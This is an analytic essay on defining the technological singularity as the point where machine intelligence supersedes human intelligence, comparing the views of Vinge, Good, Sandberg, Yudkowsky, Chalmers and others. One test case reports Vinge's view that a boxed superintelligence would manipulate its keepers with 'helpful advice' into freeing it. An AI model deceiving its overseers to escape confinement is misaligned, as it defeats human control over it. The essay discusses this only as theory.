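# The Technological Singularity Defined as Machine Intelligence Superseding Human Intelligence

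## Where the word "Singularity" comes from and what it has been used to mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which new technology, in most accounts artificial intelligence, changes human life so deeply that the past is no longer a good guide to the future. Writers have never agreed on what has to happen for it to count as a singularity. Some mean a very fast pace of technical change, others a runaway process in which machines improve themselves, and others a limit on what anyone can predict. Under one definition, the Singularity is the point where machine intelligence supersedes human intelligence, with no further requirement about the economy or society. Two people who agree on every fact about today's machines can therefore disagree about whether the Singularity has happened.

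Two other terms are common in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks at about human level. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost all domains of interest.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance by having no finite value. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. A quantity that grows over time can also have a singularity. Suppose N = C/(T − t), where t is the present date, C is a constant and T is a fixed future date. N doubles each time the remaining time halves, so the doublings get closer together as T approaches, and N has no finite value at T. An exponential curve also gets very large, but it has a finite value on every date.

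In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve of the form C/(T − t). The philosopher David Thorstad recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that continued growth along that curve would have made the population infinite by 2026. Actual population departed from the curve after 1970, and Thorstad cites projections in which it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

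The best-known case in physics is the centre of a black hole, where the density of matter and the curvature of spacetime become infinite in the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. *Singularities and Black Holes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes wide disagreement about how to define such singularities precisely. Some physicists and philosophers prefer the term "singular spacetimes", because a place where the geometry itself breaks down is hardly a location. Writers on technology often confuse the singularity with the event horizon, a boundary some distance from the centre. No light escapes from behind the horizon, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within.

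Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists infinite progress as one meaning of the term but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He names one exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose "Omega Point" theory holds that information becomes infinite as a collapsing universe ends. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain mathematical singularities, which physicists treat as signs of where the theory stops applying while still using it everywhere else. Likewise, a growth curve that goes to infinity in a particular year is probably a sign that something missing from the model will take over before then.

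### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

People wrote that machines might outdo human minds more than a century before anyone called this a "singularity". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) quotes R. Thornton, editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, who worried in 1847 that a new mechanical calculator would harm schoolchildren, and that later versions might learn to correct their own defects and then "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about the evolution of machines in 1863 and again in *Erewhon* (1872). In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long.

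The word came from a different line of thought. After the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

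Later writers usually credit the word to von Neumann, but Ulam reports only that the two men were discussing the pace of change, and does not record which of them chose the word. The sentence just before the remark concerns von Neumann's fear that civilization might come to value abstract science less. Ulam's account of the conversation does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann had worked on the theory of computing and Ulam describes that work a few pages later.

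"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the study of functions of complex numbers. Near an essential singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. On the next page, Ulam describes his friend's historical forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. If he meant both terms strictly, he was describing a history that nobody can extrapolate, rather than one in which something grows without bound. This is only a guess, because he doesn't explain the terms.

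Seven years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares a machine with people and doesn't mention speed, growth or social upheaval. Good inferred from it that upheaval would follow, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better ones. He named this process the "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He never used the word "singularity", as Danaylov points out, but he came near one of its later senses when he wrote of the machines' own designs, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

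Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*, which is the earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew part of his evidence from science fiction, where he thought writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between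 to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He quoted both Ulam and Good and distinguished between their ideas. Von Neumann, he wrote, seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. He named four ways it might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might link people so closely to computers that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

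Accounts of who coined the term differ. Sandberg credits the 1993 essay, but Vinge used the word in print a decade earlier, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The source of the metaphor is also disputed. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, holds that it comes from black holes and not from mathematics, which is plainly true of Vinge in 1983 but doubtful for Ulam, a mathematician writing for mathematicians some years before "black hole" became the standard name.

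Vinge's black hole analogy also combines two different features. The singularity proper is the knotted space-time at the centre, but the horizon hides the interior from outsiders, and Vinge was mostly interested in that hiding.

### Nine meanings

When Sandberg surveyed the literature, he counted nine meanings of the term, which he called "an unfortunately large number". The last column of the table shows whether his description of each meaning mentions intelligence.

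| Meaning | What happens | A proponent | Intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | No |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist | No |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good | Yes |
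| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute, a research organisation | Yes |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge | As one of two possible causes |
| F. Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace old ones | Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist | As one example |
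| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays off but destabilises the system until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, physicist | No |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Theodore Modis, forecaster | No |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any | No |

Five of the nine meanings don't involve intelligence. It is optional in E and F, because very rapid change of any kind could make the future impossible to foresee, and a society could reorganise itself without any new kind of mind. Only C and D require it, and C also requires a feedback loop, which D does not.

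Sandberg uses a simple model to show that sense D is separate from the other senses. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts much lower and grows linearly, as a + bt, until it eventually passes the human level. Nothing in the model accelerates or feeds back on itself, so a singularity occurs in sense D but not in sense A, B or C. He calls this a "linear takeover". He suggests that onlookers might still find it abrupt, because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

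The nine meanings overlap, and many authors mix them, as Sandberg says Vinge does in his essay. The definitions also leave open questions such as whether the change starts in one small group or spreads across the whole economy, whether it takes hours or centuries, and whether the word refers to a moment or the long process around it.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Sandberg lists alongside Good, had already proposed a shorter scheme in a 2007 post for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and an ambitious "strong claim".

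Members of the school he named Accelerating Change, including Kurzweil, start from the idea that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much changes. Their strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

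Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Just as a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move, they would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it will do.

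The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that this process produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

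Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. The core claims fit together because self-feeding progress is a way to reach minds better than ours, such minds could speed progress further, and the result would be strange. The strong claims conflict when, for example, someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person contradicts strong Event Horizon by predicting what a superhuman mind will do, and strong Intelligence Explosion by assuming that the old pace continues when thinking runs at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky gives no example of Event Horizon conflicting with Intelligence Explosion, but they do conflict, because "the ascent will continue up to the physical limits" is itself a prediction about what happens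 after superhuman minds arrive.

People are harder to sort into these schools than claims are. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs in Intelligence Explosion just as much as in Event Horizon, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this, because in it he expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales. Both schools begin with something surpassing human intelligence, but they differ over what follows.

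Yudkowsky also objected to singularities that are only definitions. He asked what made the moment described by the "inflexion point" sense (H in Sandberg's table) interesting apart from its definition. He held that a thesis needs premises and a conclusion. The same challenge applies to any definition by intelligence alone, because it specifies what the word refers to, but any claims about consequences need a separate argument.

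### What careful accounts share

Sandberg mentions critics who would drop the word, and the educational site AISafety.info notes that AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use it much. Eden was more hopeful about the term. He wrote about it for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, after years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject. He concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

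He uses "superintelligence" to mean minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores can no longer meaningfully measure them. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, but the writers he discusses track very different quantities. Good tracks intelligence, Kurzweil tracks the computing power that a dollar buys, and the economist Robin Hanson tracks economic growth. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it takes a few hours or several decades.

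The strength of this finding depends on which accounts count as "careful". Five of Sandberg's nine meanings do not mention intelligence, so Eden reaches unanimity partly by ruling some accounts out. His earlier definition with Steinhart and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), was looser, describing the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". Eden later explained that they had left out superintelligence because they took it as implied. Thorstad, working from the 2012 volume, reads the three components as a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity. On his reading, an author may choose the quantity, and he chooses intelligence for his own argument.

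A forecast can also include some of the three features without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses as a serious counterargument, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence to emerge, but he denies the discontinuity. He sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above the earlier appearances of ever more complex systems. His forecast therefore does not count as a singularity under Eden's three-part test, but it does under a definition based only on intelligence, provided that the superintelligence he expects is a machine.

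## The definition stated exactly

Chaisson's forecast counts as a singularity under one definition and fails under another, so the exact wording matters. The intelligence-based definition is a biconditional, a statement that joins two claims with "if and only if":

*The Singularity occurs at time t if and only if machine intelligence supersedes human intelligence at t.*

The "if" half means that a Singularity has occurred once machine intelligence supersedes human intelligence, even if wages, growth rates and governments stay as they were. The "only if" half means that no other change is enough. An economy that doubled every month would not be a Singularity unless machines had also overtaken people in intelligence.

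The event on the right-hand side is the crossing, in which machine intelligence passes a human standard called the baseline. In the simplest version, M(t) is the level of the most capable machine at time t, H is the baseline, and the Singularity occurs at the first t for which M(t) > H. This version assumes that both levels fit on one scale, which is open to dispute, and that "supersedes" means only "surpasses". If machines pass people in different abilities at different dates, the crossing is a period instead of a moment. Because the definition uses the first such t, the Singularity would still have occurred even if a war later destroyed every advanced computer and M(t) fell back below H.

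The definition doesn't require the machine to be conscious. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood rejects the idea that the Singularity is the moment when an AI becomes self-aware, because he thinks the threats and opportunities come from greater intelligence, with or without feelings. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence wholly by behaviour for the purposes of his argument, so objections about a machine's inner life don't affect his argument.

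### Stipulating a meaning

The definition is most useful in a conditional sentence, such as "If 'the Singularity' means the point at which machine intelligence supersedes human intelligence, then X follows." The first clause is a decision about how to use a term, which can be useful or useless. Only the claim after "then" can be false, so that claim needs an argument.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, writes that if the singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence becomes more developed than human intelligence, the growth leading up to it may be linear or even slower. He is right, because artificial intelligence that improves at a steady rate will eventually pass a fixed human level, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. Slower growth will also pass it, unless it plateaus below that point.

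Kendiukhov calls this crossing the "weak singularity". He prefers to work with a "strong singularity", in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. In his model, machine intelligence, A, starts at 1, and human intelligence stays at 100. While humans do the engineering, A doubles every 18 months, so it reaches 100 after about 10 years and the weak singularity occurs. Machines then take over the engineering, and A grows at a rate proportional to its own square (dA/dt = kA²). It goes to infinity about 2.2 years later, which is the strong singularity. Kendiukhov also tries a version in which the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. A still grows extremely fast but remains finite at every date, so only the weak singularity occurs.

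He prefers the strong definition because it avoids arguments about measurement. A quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite threshold, so it passes the human level no matter how anyone measures that level. But he concedes that no real machine can reach infinity, so the strong singularity, taken literally, never happens. The weak definition is vaguer, but it describes something that could occur.

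Other writers stipulate different meanings just as openly. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), begins his definition with "For the purposes of this article, I suppose" and then describes a machine that can redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Chalmers says he will always use the word for Good's intelligence explosion, which he thinks is "perhaps" its core sense. Neither contradicts Kendiukhov, because each is writing about a different subject.

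A report of how other people use the word can be wrong. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". According to DT Next's *AI hype*, Vinge gave the term a precise meaning in 1993: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, likewise writes that the word has a very specific and very old meaning. Sandberg's nine senses of the word are evidence against both claims, and Vinge never presented DT Next's two conditions as a definition. Shivam is more convincing when he calls Altman's remark "a claim about a word". Altman's listeners can't tell which facts would count against him until they know which meaning he intends.

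### Necessary, sufficient or both

Many authors who mention superhuman intelligence in their definitions accept only half of the biconditional.

Wood, among others, treats machines surpassing human intelligence as necessary but not sufficient for a Singularity. He defines the Singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that is triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", takes a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He insists that all four elements matter, so if machines surpassed everyone and society adjusted over fifty years, that would not be a Singularity by his definition.

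Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, introduce the Singularity as the possibility of an AGI that surpasses human intelligence, which sounds like the intelligence-based definition. They later add two conditions, that the AGI must be able to replicate and that it must become visible to the world. They consider both safe to assume, arguing that von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself and that nobody could keep an AGI secret. They support the second claim with a verse about how secrets spread.

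*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) also makes superhuman intelligence one condition among several. Its "intelligence singularity" includes an exponential rise, and the discussion ends in doubt about whether there is enough room above the human level for exponential improvement, or for more than "a small number of degrees". This doubt is much less damaging to the intelligence-based definition, because a small number of degrees is enough for machines to surpass human intelligence.

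In the "prediction horizon" sense of the word, superhuman intelligence is also sufficient but not necessary, since very rapid change of another kind would be enough. The Singularity Institute's website, as quoted by Sandberg, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This definition has no conditions about speed, growth or self-improvement, and it is the closest of the older definitions to the intelligence-based one. But it doesn't mention machines, and a drug or gene therapy that produced smarter-than-human people would also satisfy it. A machine that surpasses human intelligence is therefore sufficient for the Institute's Singularity but not necessary.

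Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as necessary for the Singularity, but it is unclear whether he also thought it sufficient. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote in 1993, adding that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Later in the same essay, however, he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. He expected superhuman minds to produce a runaway, so he didn't have to choose between the two. Anyone who thinks superhuman minds could arrive without a runaway must decide which one defines the Singularity, and Vinge didn't say in the essay which he would choose.

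The table sorts these definitions by whether machines have to surpass human intelligence, and whether it is enough if they do.

| Source | What the Singularity requires | Must machines surpass people? | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov, weak form | Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Kendiukhov, strong form | Machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time | Yes | No |
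| Singularity Institute | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | No | Yes |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence of any origin, with a runaway expected | No | Unclear |
| *The Singularity May Never Be Near* | A self-redesigning machine whose intelligence grows exponentially, far past ours | Yes | No |
| Lara and colleagues | An AGI that surpasses people, replicates and becomes visible | Yes | No |
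| Transpolitica | Superhuman AI sets off a fast and unforeseeable break in history | Yes | No |
| DT Next | Machine intelligence exceeds ours and improves itself | Yes | No |

Only Kendiukhov's weak form matches the intelligence-based definition in both columns, and he introduces it mainly to explain why he prefers the other.

### What the word "machine" excludes

The word "machine" distinguishes the intelligence-based definition from Vinge's idea of superhumanity. The definition clearly includes the first of his four routes, a superhumanly intelligent computer, and clearly excludes the fourth, biological improvement of the human brain. The other two combine people and machines. Vinge's superhuman network consists of computers "and their associated users", so it qualifies only if the computers account for the superhuman ability. A strict reading excludes the route through human-computer interfaces,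 because the users become superhumanly intelligent rather than the machines.

This is a real drawback, because Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and that building on humans should be easier than working out what we are and then constructing machines that are all of that. Wood quotes Vinge's 1983 article, where he says that "whether our work is cast in silicon or DNA" will have little effect on the results.

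Still, the narrower word "machine" has some merit, because human intelligence can only be superseded by something other than itself, and "machine" specifies what that is. If gene therapy made everyone's children brilliant, it would be odd to say that something had superseded human intelligence, since the children would be human.

Comparing machine intelligence with human intelligence only makes sense if "machine" means something that people or other machines have built. Chalmers uses the word more broadly when he argues that computers could one day emulate the brain. His first premise is "The human brain is a machine", by which he means a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. On that reading every human is already a machine, so the definition would not be comparing two different kinds of thing.

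### Five test cases

Suppose first that nanotechnology makes almost any material good cheap within ten years, while AI stalls. Life would change enormously, which would probably be a singularity under a definition based on accelerating change, but not under the intelligence-based definition. Vinge would have agreed that it is not one. He imagined a future in which engineers built extremely powerful hardware but could not automate the design work needed to take it further, so that nothing ever "woke up". He thought people would probably remember it as a golden age, but that it would also be "an end of progress". He compared it with the future the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted, and pointed out that Stent himself said transhuman intelligence would upset the prediction.

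Suppose that a laboratory builds a machine more intelligent than any human, tests it, and locks it away without ever putting it to work. Under this definition, the Singularity has happened, even if the outside world looks the same as the day before. This is probably the definition's least intuitive result. Lara and colleagues would disagree with it, since they require visibility. Vinge would doubt that the machine could be kept locked away. He thought physical confinement "intrinsically impractical", because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. But whether the machine later escapes doesn't affect whether it is already more intelligent than any human.

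In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter describes a stranger version of this case, a virtual world so advanced that outsiders see only random noise, while its inhabitants notice nothing because everything around them has sped up equally. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if nobody experiences it. Under the definition, a Singularity has occurred if the inhabitants are in fact more intelligent than people, whether or not anyone notices. But intelligence that never shows itself leaves no evidence, so the definition allows for a Singularity that nobody can confirm.

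Genetically enhanced humans don't meet the definition because they aren't machines, even if every one of them is more intelligent than the cleverest person alive today. They could still postpone the Singularity if they count towards the human baseline, H, because H would rise with each generation and machines would have to surpass a higher level. If H stays at the level of unenhanced people, the threshold doesn't change.

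An uploaded brain, meaning a computer emulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's patterns of behaviour, counts as a machine because somebody built it, even though its design came from evolution. A faithful copy is only as intelligent as the original, so an upload of the most intelligent person alive would surpass the average adult but only equal the best individual. Running the upload faster would not clearly change this. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a fast upload is no more intelligent than a slow one. Vinge called a fast upload "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that was more than a human equivalent at a higher clock speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

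The last case is a network of people and computers that can solve problems neither could solve alone. Vinge claimed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If such a team counts as a machine, and written tests are the measure, the crossing had probably happened by then, though Vinge still placed it in the future. A better test is whether the computers can surpass the human baseline without the people. If they can, machine intelligence has superseded human intelligence. Otherwise, the network may be superhuman, but it depends partly on human intelligence. This test will not settle every case, because it can be very hard to tell how much the people contribute.

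### Yudkowsky's objection

In his post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky demands premises and a conclusion, and the intelligence-based definition has neither. The definition makes "the Singularity" a name for the crossing, so saying that the crossing matters because it is the Singularity is circular and tells us nothing about the world.

Yudkowsky is right that a definition is not a thesis. But a thesis has to be about something, and a definition can say what. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion shows how the two fit together. He writes "AI+" for artificial intelligence that exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for artificial intelligence at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

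1. There will be AI+.
2. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
3. Therefore, there will be AI++.

The first premise is a prediction of a crossing, with the most intelligent human as the baseline, and the second is a claim about what comes afterwards. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second expects a Singularity in the intelligence-based sense but not in Chalmers's sense. Yudkowsky's account of the Intelligence Explosion school has the same structure. Part of the school's core claim is that if technology can create minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, a feedback loop follows. A crossing is one way to meet that condition, and having a name for it is useful.

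Another advantage of the intelligence-based definition is that it leaves out the consequences, so forecasts about them could turn out to be wrong and are worth arguing about. Under Wood's definition, the forecast "the Singularity will be quick" can't fail, because a slow one wouldn't qualify. Chalmers takes care to avoid a similar problem when he predicts superintelligence in the absence of "defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of motivation, or active prevention. He points out that the prediction would be nearly trivial if a defeater were simply anything that would prevent a singularity.

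The objection does have force against anyone who changes the meaning of "Singularity" partway through an argument. For example, someone might argue that machines now surpass human intelligence, so the Singularity has arrived, and that nobody can see past the Singularity, so nobody can predict the next twenty years. The first step uses the intelligence-based definition and the second uses the prediction horizon. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise that surpassing human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Rebuttals can make the same mistake. DT Next objects to Altman that a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model cannot improve itself as it runs. That is an objection to a self-improving singularity, but it doesn't bear on whether the model is already more intelligent than people. The article's other objection, that humans and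 machines are not progressing along a single scale, does bear on that question.

### Date, speed, consequences and value

The definition gives no date. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. They disagreed about the pace of research, which a definition cannot settle.

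Estimates of the date also depend heavily on how people measure intelligence. Kendiukhov's figure of 100 for the human level comes from comparing a leading supercomputer, at about 10¹⁷ operations per second, with the brain, at a median estimate of 10¹⁹. Estimates for the brain range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. At the low end, the supercomputer had already passed the human level when he was writing, and at the high end his arithmetic puts the crossing about 40 years away. Kendiukhov presents his numbers only as an illustration and grants that such measures are only correlates of intelligence.

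Lara and colleagues tried to measure progress directly by scoring nine abilities, including learning, creativity and reasoning, on evidence such as Deep Blue's chess and AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go. They started each ability at a probability of 50%, raised it using Bayes's theorem as evidence came in, and averaged the results to get 83%. This average is hard to interpret because a machine that needs all nine abilities can't make up for a missing one with a high score elsewhere. Two abilities, initiative and overcoming apparent contradictions, stayed at 50%. If the nine scores were independent probabilities, the chance of having all nine abilities would be about 14%. Most of the inputs are also the researchers' subjective judgements.

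The definition also leaves speed open. Machine intelligence could surpass human intelligence after decades of slow improvement or in an afternoon, and the years that follow could bring explosive progress or very little. Vinge expected progress to become much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, but someone could accept the definition and reject that prediction.

The definition also leaves open whether the Singularity would be good. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among the dangers. Wood complains that some people use "the Singularity" as though a happy outcome were part of its meaning. He recommends the science-fiction writer David Brin's distinction between a "positive singularity", in which ordinary people can share in the advances without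 being forced to, and a "negative singularity".

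## Which humans, which machines and which tasks are compared

The sentence "machine intelligence supersedes human intelligence" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which humans, machines and tasks it covers. Some machine has beaten some person at some task since the first mechanical calculators, but it will never be true that every machine beats every person at every task, because there will always be simple machines, such as pocket calculators, that can't hold a conversation. Anyone who uses the definition to make an interesting claim has chosen a comparison between these extremes, often without saying so.

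A complete claim has the form "the best [machines] outperform [humans] at [tasks]", with all three blanks filled in. Many authors also add a margin by writing "far surpass" or "much smarter". Under the intelligence-based definition, any lead is enough.

### Four human baselines

The lowest of the usual baselines is the average adult. A machine that narrowly passes it is still less intelligent than about half of all adults, so few people would say it had superseded human intelligence. The most intelligent individual is a much higher baseline, but that person may well be a poor surgeon or linguist. The best expert in each field is a higher baseline still. It is a composite, because no living person is both the best mathematician and the best diagnostician. The highest baseline is humanity working together, with its laboratories, companies and libraries, which has built particle accelerators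 that no individual could have built alone.

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He expects AI+ to follow AI within decades and thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess, so choosing the average human or the most intelligent human as the baseline could move the date of the Singularity by a generation. Some routes to AI might stall before reaching AI+. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

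The distance to AI++ depends on how one measures it. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If AI++ must be as far above that human as the human is above the mouse, it begins at 199 when distance means a difference in scores and at 10,000 when it means a ratio. Chalmers accepts that rescaling the measure can make his argument for an explosion fail, and he asks for a measure that fits our intuitions. The intelligence-based definition is safer here because it depends only on whether machines or humans score higher, and stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change that order.

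Good's ultraintelligent machine must meet a higher standard than Chalmers's AI+. It must far surpass "any man however clever" at all his intellectual activities, so it must be far better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, so an ultraintelligent machine could still be less capable than a large research institute. It also falls below Chalmers's AI++, unless "far" means a gap as large as the one between a person and a mouse. Good considered it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a machine with ordinary human attainments could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he offered no calculation.

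The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used a similar baseline in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because he did not regard them as intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This is also a problem for using humanity as the baseline, because a machine could easily beat an institution at conversation while remaining far behind it in particle physics.

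*From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires artificial superintelligence to exceed the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. This avoids arguments about whether to compare machines with individuals or groups, but the baseline is very hard to test. Losing to a real team would show that a machine falls short, but beating one would not show that it passes, because a better-organised team might still have won.

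In forecasting research, "superforecaster-level" can mean as good as the top individual forecasters or as good as many experts' combined predictions, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). In one of the studies it describes, Karger and colleagues used 200 questions, gave each participant a random 20, and compared AI models with the participants' combined answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus combines the best AI systems from earlier rounds and compares them with the combined forecasts of groups of about ten experts. Averaging forecasts cancels some individual errors, so a model could meet the individual standard by beating most members of a group and still lose to the group's combined forecast.

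### One model, many copies or every machine

Good writes of "a machine", while Bostrom allows "an ensemble of networked computers". The difference matters because many programs are specialists. If one program is the best at chess, another at translation and a third at proving theorems, choosing the best machine for each task credits machines with a combination of abilities that no single machine has. This is fair if humans are also represented by their best expert at each task. Comparing a collection of specialist programs with one person, or one model with all of humanity, is less fair but can still be useful if the speaker makes clear what is being compared.

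Anyone with enough hardware can also run thousands of copies of one model. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter considers a virtual society that uses all its extra computing power to add new members. No individual becomes much more intelligent, because none gets more computing power. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter doubts that a colony's intelligence must keep rising as it grows, and he sees no clear link between how many individuals are involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

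Good evidence on how much extra minds add is hard to find. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that experiments in the field went from fairly simple to "insanely hard" in a few years. The first commenter had not published the analysis, and a count of advances could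 not show whether extra scientists add little or discoveries have become harder. In either case, a million copies of a good researcher would probably produce much less than a million times as much as one.

Copies of a machine also cost money, and without a limit on spending, a machine could win simply because its owner spent more. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) compares machines and human experts under the same constraints, including the same limits on price.

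### The choice of tasks

The strictest choice of tasks is "all cognitive tasks", which means that a single exception would rule out a Singularity. For example, there would be no Singularity if people remained slightly better at guessing which jokes would amuse their friends, even if machines were far ahead in physics. "Virtually all" tasks allows exceptions but requires a way to count tasks, and medicine could count as one task or as ten thousand.

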